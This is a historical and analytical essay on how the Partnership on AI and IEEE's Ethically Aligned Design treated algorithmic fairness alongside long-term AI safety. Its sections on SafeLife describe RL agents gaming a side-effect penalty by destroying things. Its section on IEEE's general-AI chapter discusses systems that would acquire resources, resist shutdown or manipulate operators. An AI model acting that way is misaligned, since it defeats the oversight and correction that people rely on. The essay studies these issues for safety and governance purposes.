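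Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were the first co-chairs. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) reported the news for the Future of Life Institute and included a comment from Nick Bostrom, which also did not mention superintelligence. He found it "encouraging" that the industry was creating a place to discuss responsible innovation.

### Who governed it and who joined

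In January 2017 Apple joined as a founding company and six people from outside the companies joined the board, so companies and outsiders each held six seats. The outsiders included people who could speak with authority about both sets of concerns. Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked whether people would use AI to perpetuate existing biases. She said she would leave if the Partnership proved toothless, according to Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017). Dario Amodei of OpenAI was a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

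The membership soon had the same mix:

| Joined | Groups concerned with rights, discrimination or social effects | Groups concerned with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | ACLU | OpenAI |
| May 2017 | Data & Society, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch, Upturn | Future of Humanity Institute, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence |
| October 2017 | AI Now Institute, Amnesty International, Article 19 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Future of Life Institute |
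| August 2018 | UNI Global Union, Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies | None |

The Leverhulme Centre could fit either category. Its director, Stephen Cave, said the Centre shared the Partnership's mission of making AI "safe, responsible and fair", according to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence joins international coalition*. None of the announcements mentions MIRI. The Partnership on AI's *Building a Community of Practice* (2018) records that the Partnership had more than 80 members by November 2018.

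At a two-day retreat in Chicago in 2017, the board also heard from Julia Angwin, who led ProPublica's COMPAS investigation, and Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped prove that the measures of fairness at issue in the COMPAS dispute conflict with each other. The Partnership on AI called the guests' perspectives thoughtful but did not publish what they said. That October it hired Terah Lyons, who had helped run the White House's AI initiative, as its first executive director.

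### The eight tenets

The founders' tenets are about a page long. The table paraphrases the full text of the Partnership on AI's *Tenets* and lists the five parts of the sixth tenet separately.

| Tenet | Commitment | What it can apply to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible | Both |
| 2 | Educate the public, listen to it and answer its questions | Both, but only as topics of conversation |
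| 3 | Support open research and dialogue on the implications of AI | Both, as subjects of research |
| 4 | Make AI research and development accountable to a broad range of stakeholders | Both, though only while people are developing the system |
| 5 | Include businesses, so that members understand the concerns of each domain | Mainly deployed algorithms, since general AI would not belong to one domain |
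| 6a | Protect privacy and security | Both |
| 6b | Try to understand and respect the interests of everyone AI may affect | Both |
| 6c | Keep researchers and engineers socially responsible | Both, through the people who build them |
| 6d | Ensure that AI is robust, reliable and trustworthy and "operates within secure constraints" | Both, with more to say about agents |
| 6e | Oppose uses that violate human rights or international conventions, and promote technology that does no harm | Both |
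| 7 | Make AI systems understandable and interpretable, in order to explain the technology | Both, with different meanings |
| 8 | Build cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers | Both, through the people who build them |

The tenets do not mention general AI or superintelligence. They also do not mention bias, discrimination or fairness, and they do not use the word "safety."

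Most of the tenets describe how members should behave. Only parts of the sixth and the seventh describe what an AI system should be like, and those are the best places to look for a connection.

If the founders had defined "secure constraints" as keeping a system within the conditions that someone has tested, a court and a robotics laboratory would have had the same duty. A court might have met it by using COMPAS only for the decisions it was built for, which did not include sentencing. A laboratory might have limited which rooms the cleaning robot could enter or which objects it could touch. But the founders did not explain the phrase, and a company could equally read it as a promise to keep hackers out.

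The seventh tenet's stated purpose, "explaining the technology", is weak. Northpointe could achieve it with a leaflet about how risk scores work, but a defendant who wants to challenge a score needs to know how the software reached that particular number. A general explanation would not help someone worried about a capable agent either, because they need to know what goals the agent is actually pursuing.

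Such broad wording was arguably useful if the aim was to bring together groups with different priorities. The University of Cambridge's announcement describes the members as sharing a belief in the tenets, and Human Rights Watch and the Future of Humanity Institute could both hold that belief without first agreeing on which problem mattered more. A tenet about superintelligence might have put off people who, like Parloff, thought the subject premature.

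But it cannot also count as agreement about how their concerns relate, because each group could take "trustworthy" to refer to its own problem and ignore the other's. The tenets did not connect these concerns and left that work to the organisation, so what the Partnership did next is better evidence than the wording.

### Separate pillars for safety and fairness

The Partnership organised its work under seven "thematic pillars", which Data & Society listed when it joined. "Safety-Critical AI" and "Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI" are separate pillars. The other five cover labour, collaboration between people and AI, social influences, social good and special initiatives.

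The safety pillar in the Partnership on AI's *About Us* covers AI tools that "supplement or replace human decision-making" in areas such as healthcare and transportation. The Partnership wanted these tools to be trustworthy, safe to use, and "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of everyone they affect. The pillar is broad enough that a COMPAS bail score would seem to fall under it too, since the score supplements a judge's decision and affects the defendant most.

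The sentence also raises the hard question of whose values a system should be aligned with. Researchers often discuss aligning a system with its user or designer, but the Partnership wrote of the people affected. When a court uses the bail score, the result affects the defendant, the victim and the neighbours, who may want different things. A system cannot satisfy all of them if their preferences conflict. The same problem would arise for a powerful agent that affected millions of people. This question concerns both fairness and alignment, but the pillar does not pursue it and ends with a promise to study AI in "safety-critical application areas".

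The Future of Humanity Institute quoted this sentence when it joined the Partnership, and chose to focus on the safety pillar. It connected the Partnership's work to papers it had written with DeepMind on agents that do not avoid or interfere with human interruption. Those papers address a long-term concern, which the pillar's text about hospitals and cars does not exclude.

The Partnership placed criminal justice under its fairness pillar, where it wanted methods to detect and correct biases hidden in data. A third pillar, on collaboration between people and AI, includes systems that work with people "to resolve uncertainties about human goals". This resembles the Future of Humanity Institute's proposal to the White House for research on learning what people prefer, though the Partnership's examples were tools for doctors and drivers. The pillars overlap considerably, but the text includes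 no instruction for members working under one to consult those working under another.

### What the working groups did

Members met in Berlin in October 2017. Heer (2018), who belonged to the fairness group, recalls that this meeting and later surveys of the members led to three working groups. The Partnership launched these groups, on labour, fairness and safety, in April and May 2018.

Verity Harding of DeepMind, a laboratory building agents, chaired the fairness group with Ed Felten, who had chaired the White House subcommittee and was now back at Princeton. The group had 70 representatives, according to the Partnership on AI's *"Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" Working Group launches in London*. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, chaired the safety group with Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft. Outsiders might have expected someone from DeepMind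 to lead the safety group and someone from the Electronic Frontier Foundation to lead the fairness group.

The charter of the Partnership on AI's safety group, *Safety-Critical AI*, comes closer than the tenets do to stating a link between short-term and longer-term concerns. It describes how to make AI safe as both an "urgent short-term question" and a "pressing longer-term question". The members joined the two because they thought people would need technical and social foundations for making systems safe and predictable as those systems became more capable. They also wanted to learn how successes in one area could be applied to others.

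However, "short-term" in the charter mostly refers to accidents and attacks. The charter's examples are medicine, transportation, engineering and computer security, not bail or hiring. It connects the safety of current AI with the safety of future AI, and leaves discrimination to the other group. Readers could easily mistake this for an attempt to integrate the two sets of concerns, because the charter uses both "short-term" and "longer-term".

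In the charter, the members asked who decides what counts as safe, and how users and regulators should influence the values that developers build in. This question also applies to bail scores, because someone has to decide which errors are acceptable in them. If the fairness and safety groups had answered it together, the result could have been useful to both.

The fairness group's main result instead addressed a problem it already knew, the use of risk assessment tools to decide whom to detain before trial. A California law would have required courts to use such tools. In April 2019 the Partnership on AI published a report on their use across the United States, with suggestions or text from 30 to 40 member organisations. The report advised policymakers either to avoid using algorithms to decide on incarceration or to meet minimum standards for data and transparency, according to VentureBeat's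 *Algorithms aren't ready to automate pretrial bail hearings*. This advice was much more definite than the tenets and directly addressed fairness concerns, but the report contained no comparable demand about agents.

Fairness and other present-day issues also dominated the plans for 2020. The Partnership on AI's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists five focus areas: algorithmic decisions, documentation, the media, labour, and benchmarks for "responsible and safe AI". The last of these included safety research.

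### SafeLife and the problem of side effects

The safety work produced one substantial experiment, SafeLife, which the Partnership released in December 2019. It is a simulated world for testing whether agents can do a job without damaging other things. It uses a grid in place of the cleaning robot's office so researchers can count the damage.

The grid follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is alive or dead. A living cell survives a step only if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules can produce patterns that stay still, repeat or spread. The Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* describes adding an agent that can move, create cells and destroy them. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones, and should leave green and yellow patterns alone.

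Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, trained agents by reinforcement learning and measured both the points the agents earned and their side effects. The researchers used five kinds of task, each with 100 fixed test levels. Agents with no penalty for side effects did their tasks but often wrecked the rest of the level. One learned that the easiest way to remove red cells was to disrupt everything.

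The researchers then tried a simple penalty, which cost the agent points whenever a cell differed from its starting state. The results depended on the task:

- On a still board, an agent removing red patterns left the green ones intact, but worked more slowly and missed some red cells.
- On a still board, an agent building patterns became so cautious that it wandered about without finishing.
- On a changing board, an agent destroyed the cells that were producing a yellow pattern, because the pattern's growth was costing it points.
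- On a board with a maze-like route to an exit, even a slight penalty stopped agents from finding the exit and hardly made them safer.

The changing board shows the difficulty most clearly. Suppose the agent loses a tenth of a point for each changed cell, and the yellow pattern will change 200 cells if left alone. The agent then loses 20 points by doing nothing. If destroying the source changes only ten cells, it loses one point, so the penalty rewards the interference it was supposed to prevent. Amodei and his co-authors had predicted this in 2016.

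SafeLife is good evidence that the problem can occur in a system researchers can build, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because its agents operate on a small grid and do not resist being switched off. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) continued the work with Intel, a Partnership member, in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, and looked for an idea of safety that would apply across an environment whatever the agent's task.

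The Partnership described SafeLife as part of an effort to develop benchmarks for "safety, fairness, and other ethical objectives". It said it grouped these objectives because benchmarks influence what machine-learning researchers work on. But SafeLife contains no people, and a pattern's colour does not represent a social group. A company could score perfectly on it and still sell a discriminatory hiring filter. The experiment addressed the safety of present and future agents, and its only link to fairness was that it belonged to the same benchmarking effort.

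The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, was better suited to serving both concerns. It has collected more than 1,000 reports of AI failures, according to the Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*. It can include both a biased score and an agent that damages something, and researchers can compare them without first agreeing on a theory. But it can only include failures that have happened, so in 2020 people could use it to learn from deployed algorithms, but could learn about superintelligent agents only by analogy.

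### Access Now's departure

Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. When it joined, it warned in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards behind them.

Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that it was leaving partly because it saw a shrinking role for civil society. It had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society groups systematically. It also said that members' views differed so radically that the resulting publications were of little use to it. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership to agree.

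Facial recognition directly tested tenet 6e, the commitment to oppose uses of AI that violate human rights. The Partnership had published educational material about the technology but taken no position on its use. Among its members, the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were well-known vendors, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

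Lyons replied that changing industry practice took time and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. She pointed to companies' participation in a challenge to detect deepfakes (convincing faked video). She also mentioned incremental changes on fairness, but declined to name the companies that had made them. On facial recognition, she said that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact and was not always the best organisation to take a stance.

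Her point about time was fair, since the organisation was so young. But without names or details, outsiders could not check whether the tenets had changed any company's behaviour. Access Now's account is also limited, since it was one of more than 100 members and the ACLU had stayed.

The letter does not mention future AI. The conflict was between a civil-society group and companies over a technology already in use, and it shows that the tenets could do little to settle disputes even within one set of concerns. It is not evidence that fairness and long-term safety researchers were unable to work together.

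### From foundation models to agents

In 2023 the Partnership on AI addressed foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can use them for many tasks. Its *Model Deployment Guidance* gives developers different recommendations depending on how capable a model is and how it will be released. The capability categories range from narrow-purpose models to "frontier" models, the most advanced. If a model falls between two categories, the developer must choose the more capable one.

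This guidance addressed both concerns more fully than anything else the Partnership produced. Its 22 guidelines follow what the Partnership calls a "holistic view of safety", which includes bias, overreliance, the treatment of workers and malicious use. In 2024 the Partnership described systems that would soon carry out complex digital tasks autonomously, and warned that new risks would arise as capabilities increased. A developer using the guidance has to consider discrimination and advanced capabilities in the same process.

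The guidance covers foundation models, so it would not cover simpler systems such as COMPAS. The people most likely to face an older risk score therefore gained nothing from this particular link.

By 2025 the Partnership was studying agents that companies could already use. Its *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the nature of risk changes when a system acts directly through digital tools. Prototypes could book flights, and developers hoped for agents that would negotiate contracts or help with healthcare decisions. According to the Partnership, a later report found that common software for building agents does not consistently keep the records a company needs to monitor them.

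Srikumar explains in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that records matter because constraints work for failures someone has predicted, and monitoring is needed for the rest. Srikumar leads the Partnership's AI safety programme and also advises the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, but writes about agents that are already making transactions and decisions affecting people. Separating deployed algorithms from future agents made more sense in 2016, when the agents were still hypothetical. An agent that helps decide who gets healthcare could both discriminate and exceed its instructions, and one good log could help investigators find both failures.

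The Partnership did not clearly take that opportunity in its programmes. Its 2026 website lists programmes on AI safety, labour, public policy and human connection, but none with fairness in its name. This is weak evidence, because work on discrimination may continue under another heading. But one of the first three working groups was on fairness, so the change suggests that the Partnership moved its attention from one subject to another more than it combined them.

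### The four questions applied to the tenets

The tenets have no separate half about future agents that an editor could remove, so a variation on the fourth question works better. The founders could have kept all eight tenets unchanged if they had become certain in 2016 that general AI was impossible, or if every court had stopped using risk scores. What the tenets require for one concern doesn't depend on the other.

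The tenets don't give a common cause for these problems. The safety group's charter gives part of one, because it concerns systems that must behave safely in conditions nobody anticipated. That description fits Google's photo error and the cleaning robot, but not the conflict over which errors a bail score should make.

The tenets set common requirements, such as robustness and interpretability, but in too little detail for a developer to act on. The deployment guidance provides more detail by changing its recommendations as models become more capable.

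The tenets have no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Tenets 3 and 8 favour openness and tenet 6 favours security, so a laboratory deciding whether to publish a dangerous method could cite whichever it preferred. Years after members had signed up to the tenets, the Partnership issued recommendations on publishing AI research (2021) and guidance that distinguishes open from closed releases (2023).

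## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design (2016–2019)

The IEEE has more than 400,000 members and publishes ethical advice as well as technical standards, including the one for Wi-Fi. An idea from an IEEE ethics committee could therefore end up in a product, whereas the Partnership on AI could only ask its members to keep their promises.

IEEE published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide for anyone who researches, designs, makes or promotes AI, on 13 December 2016. This version has a seven-page chapter on general AI and superintelligence. The White House had given superintelligence half a page, and the Partnership's tenets had not mentioned it. In 2019 IEEE published the finished guide without that chapter.

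### Separate committees for separate chapters

More than a hundred people, most of them from North America and Europe, contributed to version 1. They worked in committees, and each committee wrote one chapter as a series of "issues", which are problems stated in a sentence or so, such as "Ethics is not part of degree programs." For each issue, the committee gave background, a "candidate recommendation" and usually further reading. IEEE called the recommendations "candidate" because the members had not yet agreed on final ones.

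| Chapter of version 1 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1. General Principles | Human rights, responsibility, transparency and public education, for all types of AI |
| 2. Embedding Values into Autonomous Intelligent Systems | Finding a community's norms, building them into a system and testing the result; includes algorithmic bias |
| 3. Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design | Training engineers, company practice, documentation and oversight of algorithms |
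| 4. Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Preventing harm from future, highly capable systems |
| 5. Personal Data and Individual Access Control | People's control over information about themselves |
| 6. Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems | Human control of weapons, and accountability for them |
| 7. Economics/Humanitarian Issues | Jobs, retraining and developing countries |
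| 8. Law | Legal accountability, transparency and individual rights |

IEEE called the guide a working reference tool, not a policy statement or a standard, and warned that members might not have reached a consensus even on their own committee's text. The chapter on general AI is therefore poor evidence of what the people writing about bias believed, and vice versa. Adrian Colyer, who summarised computing papers on a blog, remarked in *Ethically aligned design* (2017) that each of the eight sections seemed to come from a different sub-committee.

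IEEE accepted comments until March 2017 and received more than two hundred pages. Version 2 followed in December 2017 with five new chapters, on classical ethics, well-being, policy, mixed reality and affective computing (machines that detect or imitate emotion). In its summary of version 2, IEEE listed embedding values under "Foundations" and general AI under "Future Technology Concerns", along with weapons, mixed reality and affective computing. The second label was imprecise, since IEEE acknowledged that some systems already in use had rudimentary synthetic emotions.

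The same summary called the subject "alleged" general AI. Version 1 of the committee's work had stated as fact that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, but the summary attributed this to "some theories". Although this looks like a demotion, the word "alleged" may reflect a wider unease about the field's vocabulary more than doubts about one committee. The summary also mentions the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" of machines in general, and the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) refers to "so-called 'Artificial Intelligence'".

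### Bias as a problem of community norms

The Embedding Values committee thought it was still hard to imagine a computer containing anything that directly corresponded to a value. It considered norms a more realistic goal and described them as instructions to act in defined ways in defined contexts. A system that followed a community's whole network of norms would also reflect the community's values.

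The committee divided the work of building norms into machines into three steps. For a hospital robot, researchers would first study what patients and staff expect of anyone working there, such as knocking before entering a room. Engineers would then build those norms into the robot. Finally, people from the hospital would test it in a safe setting, and testing would continue for as long as it was in use. A self-driving car would need different norms, and IEEE did not think a universal set was realistic.

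Algorithmic bias is one of seven issues in the chapter. Most of the examples are machines that sense people or interact with them. One system might assume that everyone has two arms. Another might recognise faces badly, or not at all, because its developers trained it only on white faces. The committee also cited research on word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words that software learns from text. The research found that embeddings linked men with programming and women with homemaking. The committee recommended that designers involve people from the affected groups at every stage, from design to marketing.

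The chapter does not discuss court risk scores such as COMPAS. Even the fairness material was split between committees, and the Methodologies chapter is a better source for research on fairness in machine learning. Its reading list includes an essay by Moritz Hardt and work on "disparate impact", where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others.

The committee advised designers facing conflicting values to give priority to those shared by larger groups of stakeholders, which makes bias harder to deal with. In Hardt's example of a filter for false names, most of the majority might prefer a strict filter because it rarely affects them, although it wrongly flags a much larger share of a small minority. The committee would probably have objected to the strict filter, since it also asked for "special attention" to vulnerable and under-represented people. But it did not say how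 much a small group's interests should count against a large group's preferences, which is the main thing a designer would need to know.

Following local norms can be unfair. If employers in a town have always preferred men for certain jobs, a hiring filter that learns the town's norms will favor men too. Bringing women into the design process might expose the problem, but the designer would still have to decide which norm to follow.

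The committee's definition of "vulnerable" is a more promising link between fairness and safety. It includes ethnic minorities, children and prisoners, as well as passengers in a self-driving car and factory workers beside a 400-pound robot. The passengers and workers are vulnerable because they rely on the machine or are physically weaker than it. By that reasoning, everyone would be vulnerable to a superintelligent agent, though the committee did not extend the argument that far.

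### General AI as a problem of objectives and control

According to IEEE, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the general-AI committee. Its chapter begins with the problem of designers specifying a system's objective wrongly or imprecisely. The committee cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot as an example, and work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

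Ethically Aligned Design then added an argument from Bostrom and the researcher Steve Omohundro about "convergent instrumental subgoals", which are intermediate goals that help with almost any final goal. Money and computing power, for example, are useful both for curing a disease and for winning at chess, and a system must stay switched on to do either. A sufficiently capable system would therefore tend to gather resources and protect itself unless its objective explicitly discouraged this. In 2016 this was a theoretical prediction, and the committee gave no example of a system that had behaved this way.

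IEEE lists five goals for research teams:

- contribute to research on concrete safety problems
- make systems transparent enough for their operators to understand their reasoning
- build secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe
- ensure that systems fail gracefully when attacked or when conditions change
- make systems "corrigible", so that they accept being shut down or modified and, if necessary, help with it

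The committee also wanted teams to start work on safety early, because adding it to a finished system may be difficult. Its example was the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the beginning. This saved memory, but a program that doesn't check the length can write past the space set aside for the text, and attackers have exploited such errors ever since. The committee thought the designers might have avoided the problem if they had considered security.

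An analogy with C shows how an early choice can become hard to reverse, but it cannot show how hard it will be to correct a future AI system. Early choices about simple algorithms can become hard to reverse too. Once Wisconsin relied on COMPAS, replacing it would have meant changing the work of judges, prisons and parole officers.

In this chapter, a system is "safe by design" if, when everything goes to plan, it would be safe even without monitors, restrictions or a secure "box" around it. A system does not qualify if it would gain by manipulating its operators and fails to do so only because engineers have limited its actions. *Ethically Aligned Design* still recommends those precautions, but as a backup. A similar test could apply to a hiring filter. If a manager has to correct its discriminatory choices, the company has added a safeguard without making the filter itself fair.

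The committee also recommended review boards of impartial experts, who would follow a project from its beginning. A board would hold a special review if the system greatly exceeded expectations, improved itself rapidly or resisted correction. DeepMind and Lucid AI had already set up boards, and the committee hoped that groups such as the Partnership on AI would develop common standards for such boards.

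### Two ideas of alignment

Both committees wrote about alignment, but they differed about whose values a system should match and what was likely to go wrong.

| | Embedding Values | Safety and Beneficence of general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values or interests | Those of the community where the system works | Those of its operators, with benefit to all humanity as a wider aim |
| What may go wrong | Designers miss or misjudge norms; norms conflict; data or design is biased | The objective is wrong, and the system pursues it in harmful ways |
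| How to check | Trials with users and evaluation by outsiders | Safety research, secure testing and review boards |
| Research cited | Mostly machine ethics, human–robot interaction and disability | Mostly AI safety, including work by MIRI and Bostrom |

The committees had a chance to share ideas. Mallah sat on the initiative's executive committee with Francesca Rossi, who co-chaired the Embedding Values committee with Bertram Malle, according to the list that IEEE published in 2019. The committees' chapters in version 1 show little sign of such an exchange, since neither refers readers to the other and they cite no work in common.

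Both committees recommend a "common good principle", but they mean different things by it. The Embedding Values committee took its principle from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, as a way to settle differences between stakeholder groups. The general-AI committee took its principle from Bostrom, and it concerns who should benefit from superintelligence.

The Embedding Values committee came closest to connecting the two chapters when it listed names for its field of research, including "value alignment", "safe AI" and "friendly AI", a term that Yudkowsky had made familiar. It added that progress in this field might determine whether increasingly autonomous systems were safe. The committee apparently thought that the two chapters belonged to the same field, so the missing cross-reference is hard to explain except by the way the committees worked.

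This was a loss for readers, because each committee answered a question that the other left open. The general-AI committee wrote about aligning a system with the interests of its operators, which for a bail score means the court. The Embedding Values committee started from the whole community that a system affects, which would include the defendants.

The Embedding Values committee assumed that careful testing would show whether a system had adopted the right norms. Its example of a norm that applies only to machines was that people might expect one to destroy itself to prevent harm to a human. The general-AI committee explained that a capable system might not do so, because once destroyed it could no longer pursue its objective. It also warned about systems that move from a small test environment to a larger world. Both points are reasons to doubt that good behaviour in a trial will last,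 and they would have strengthened the chapter on embedding values.

The general-AI chapter also leaves a tension unresolved. A corrigible system lets its operators change it, so bad operators could give it bad goals. But the committee also wanted good outcomes to depend as little as possible on the operators' virtue. A laboratory might need both corrigibility and this independence, even though making a system easier for its operators to control could make their character matter more.

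### Whether the General Principles apply to both

In version 1, the General Principles committee wrote that its concerns applied to "all types" of AI. Its examples were care robots, driverless cars, medical diagnosis systems, personal assistants and chatbots. The committee did not mention general AI, though "all types" would include it.

The human rights principle gives some guidance on deployed algorithms. The hiring filter that follows a town's preference for men would violate it, because *Ethically Aligned Design* lists the UN convention on discrimination against women among the documents to respect. Human rights can therefore limit which norms designers take from a community. The principle is less helpful in the dispute over COMPAS, since both sides could say they were opposing discrimination.

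Ethically Aligned Design called for transparency standards with measurable, testable levels, rather than one requirement for every system, and it expected different people to need different kinds of information. The user of a domestic robot might press a "why-did-you-do-that button". A certification agency would see the algorithms and the evidence that they had been verified. An accident investigator would get a record of the machine's sensor data and internal state, like the one kept by an aircraft's flight recorder. This approach is much more useful than the Partnership's tenet about making systems understandable, and a defendant could ask for the equivalent of the button.

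The committee's requirement that it always be possible to find the root cause of any harm is harder to apply to the most capable future systems. Flight recorders make flying safer because investigators learn from one crash how to prevent the next, but if a superintelligent system caused a catastrophe, there might be no later chance to use the lesson. The principles also require AI to be "verifiably safe and secure" throughout its life, which would cover such a system, but only the general-AI committee tried to explain what this would involve.

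### Public comments on version 2

IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reprints more than 70 submissions on version 2, including ones from Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and a forum on faith and science in Ontario. Sixteen were from teams of engineering students at the University of Virginia, so the number of submissions expressing a view is a poor guide to how widely it was held.

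Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources, asked where the guide dealt with the ethics of classification (how systems sort people) and pointed IEEE to Kate Crawford's work. She wanted an end to "the imagery of men and robots taking over" because she thought frightening people did not work. She also thought a single page of questions would change behaviour more than a full report.

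Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, argued that industries had never regulated themselves well and asked for unbiased outside checks. In version 1, the Methodologies committee had already proposed an independent, internationally coordinated body to check whether AI products met ethical criteria, citing Andrew Tutt's proposal for an agency like the one that approves medicines in the United States. The general-AI committee asked only that organisations set up their own review boards. Together, these proposals would have placed weaker oversight on more powerful systems. A robot babysitter would have needed approval from an independent body, while a laboratory trying to build superintelligence would have answered to a board of its own choosing.

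Emil Vlad, an engineer, sent 18 detailed comments. He wanted IEEE to extend the rules for existing automated systems to AI, including GAMAB, a safety principle that requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. GAMAB is a sensible starting point for a self-driving car, but superintelligence would have no predecessor to compare it with. For a bail score, a court would have to compare the software with unaided judges, and an overall comparison would hide the disagreement about which errors matter most.

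Vlad also suggested that engineers build ethically neutral systems and let users enter their own values as settings. He compared such a system to a knife, which can do good or harm depending on who holds it. This design might help in the COMPAS dispute, because a court would have to choose openly which errors it preferred. But it would be dangerous in a very powerful agent, and it contradicts the general-AI committee's advice to rely as little as possible on the operators' virtue.

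His other objections concerned both kinds of system. He expected AI to become harder to understand as it grew more capable, so transparency would be most difficult where the stakes were highest. He also pointed out that shutting down can be unsafe. An aircraft's flight management system, for example, has to keep working in a reduced mode because stopping could cause an accident. A machine that accepts shutdown may therefore also need a safe way to stop.

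### The First Edition without the general-AI chapter

The First Edition of 2019 has eleven chapters. IEEE left out the draft chapters on general AI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (formerly mixed reality) for "timing reasons". It thanked Bourgon and Mallah for their continuing work and said that each omitted chapter could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere once it had passed review. It is unclear whether IEEE published a final version of the general-AI chapter.

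The explanation is plausible. Committees were supposed to vote on every recommendation before the final edition, and a group might have run late. If IEEE had wanted to distance itself from talk of superintelligence, it would have had no obvious reason to omit extended reality as well. But publishing the rest without waiting for the general-AI chapter shows that IEEE did not consider it essential.

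The General Principles offer a way to check whether anything else depended on the chapter.

| Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2017) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Human benefit (on human rights) | Human rights | Human rights |
| | Well-being | Well-being |
| | | Data agency |
| | | Effectiveness |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability |
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
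| Education and awareness | Awareness of misuse | Awareness of misuse |
| | | Competence |

The 2019 First Edition keeps all five principles from version 2 and adds three. Two of the new ones would help against careless use of COMPAS. Effectiveness requires evidence that a system is fit for its purpose, and competence requires operators to have the knowledge and skill to use it safely. None of the eight principles, as summarized in the First Edition, refers to general AI, shutdown or correction. The principles in version 2 didn't either, so they lost no coverage of these topics when the chapter was removed.

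In its summary of version 2, IEEE wrote that the final version would very likely be organized by themes or principles instead of by committee. That structure could have made the chapter much harder to remove. A chapter on testing, for example, might have covered both biased data and agents that behave differently outside the laboratory, and the editors could not have dropped one topic without rewriting the discussion of the other. The First Edition added an introductory chapter that connects the others to the General Principles, but most chapters still match the committees.

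IEEE also dropped the chapters on weapons and extended reality in the same way, so the omission of general AI is better explained by how IEEE assembled the guide than by anything specific to general AI. The editors could probably have left out the chapter on affective computing just as easily.

### What became a standard

*Ethically Aligned Design* inspired the P7000 series of standards projects, through which committees could also influence engineers. The series had three projects in December 2016, on design processes, transparency and data privacy. A year later IEEE listed eleven, including P7003 on algorithmic bias and P7009 on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

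IEEE approved both as full standards in 2024, as IEEE 7003-2024 and IEEE 7009-2024, and published the first, on bias, in January 2025. Engineers can now use either standard without knowing about *Ethically Aligned Design*. Approval took about seven years, during which companies deployed many systems.

The two projects overlap. P7003 set out to help developers define and communicate the conditions for which they had designed and validated an algorithm, so that people would not use it outside them. Wisconsin made that kind of mistake when it used COMPAS for sentencing, as would someone who moved a cleaning robot from a factory to an office without retraining it. Failing safely when conditions change was also one of the general-AI committee's five goals. But IEEE gave bias and fail-safe design to separate working groups, much as it had given the chapters to separate committees.

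Of the eleven projects, P7009 is the closest to the general-AI chapter, but it covers what the committee considered a backup. The committee's first concern was to build systems with no incentive to cause harm, and none of the project titles mentions that or general AI. A practical reason for this gap is that a standard has to describe something people can check, and in 2017 there was no agreed way to measure whether an agent would resist being switched off.

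### The four questions applied to *Ethically Aligned Design*

In 2019, IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design* with the chapter on embedding values but without the chapter on general AI. Removing that chapter required no changes to the General Principles.

The Methodologies chapter of version 1 contains the best candidate for a common cause. Its committee warned about "black-box" components, which developers use without fully understanding them. The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee an AI system would work as intended in every circumstance, and IEEE said that such components carry a greater risk of unforeseen "errors, biases and harms." Poorly understood components would explain a biased face-recognition system and an agent with an unexpected strategy, but not the dispute over COMPAS, whose calculation is simple.

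Version 1 also contains the most specific requirement in the guide that covers both deployed algorithms and future agents. Under the principle of responsibility, the committee proposed registering each system's intended use, training data and "optimization goal/loss function/reward function", among other details. COMPAS's entry for intended use would have shown the Wisconsin judge that the score was not meant for sentencing. The cleaning robot's entry for its reward function could have helped a reviewer who knew what to look for spot the loophole with the camera.

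To resolve conflicts between openness and caution, the general-AI committee advised researchers to share safety work freely but weigh the risks before publishing other results. This is clearer than anything in the Partnership's tenets, but it does not settle how to treat work that belongs to both categories, such as an audit that finds discrimination in a very capable model and also reveals how to misuse it. The General Principles favour letting people see how a system reached its decisions, and neither committee explained which advice should take priority.

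## The Asilomar AI Principles (January 2017)

The Future of Life Institute brought nearly 160 people to the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California from 5 to 8 January 2017 to discuss the future of AI and vote on a list of principles. IEEE had published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* about three weeks earlier, with each committee writing its own chapter. At Asilomar, the same people judged every principle, including those on courts and those on superintelligence.

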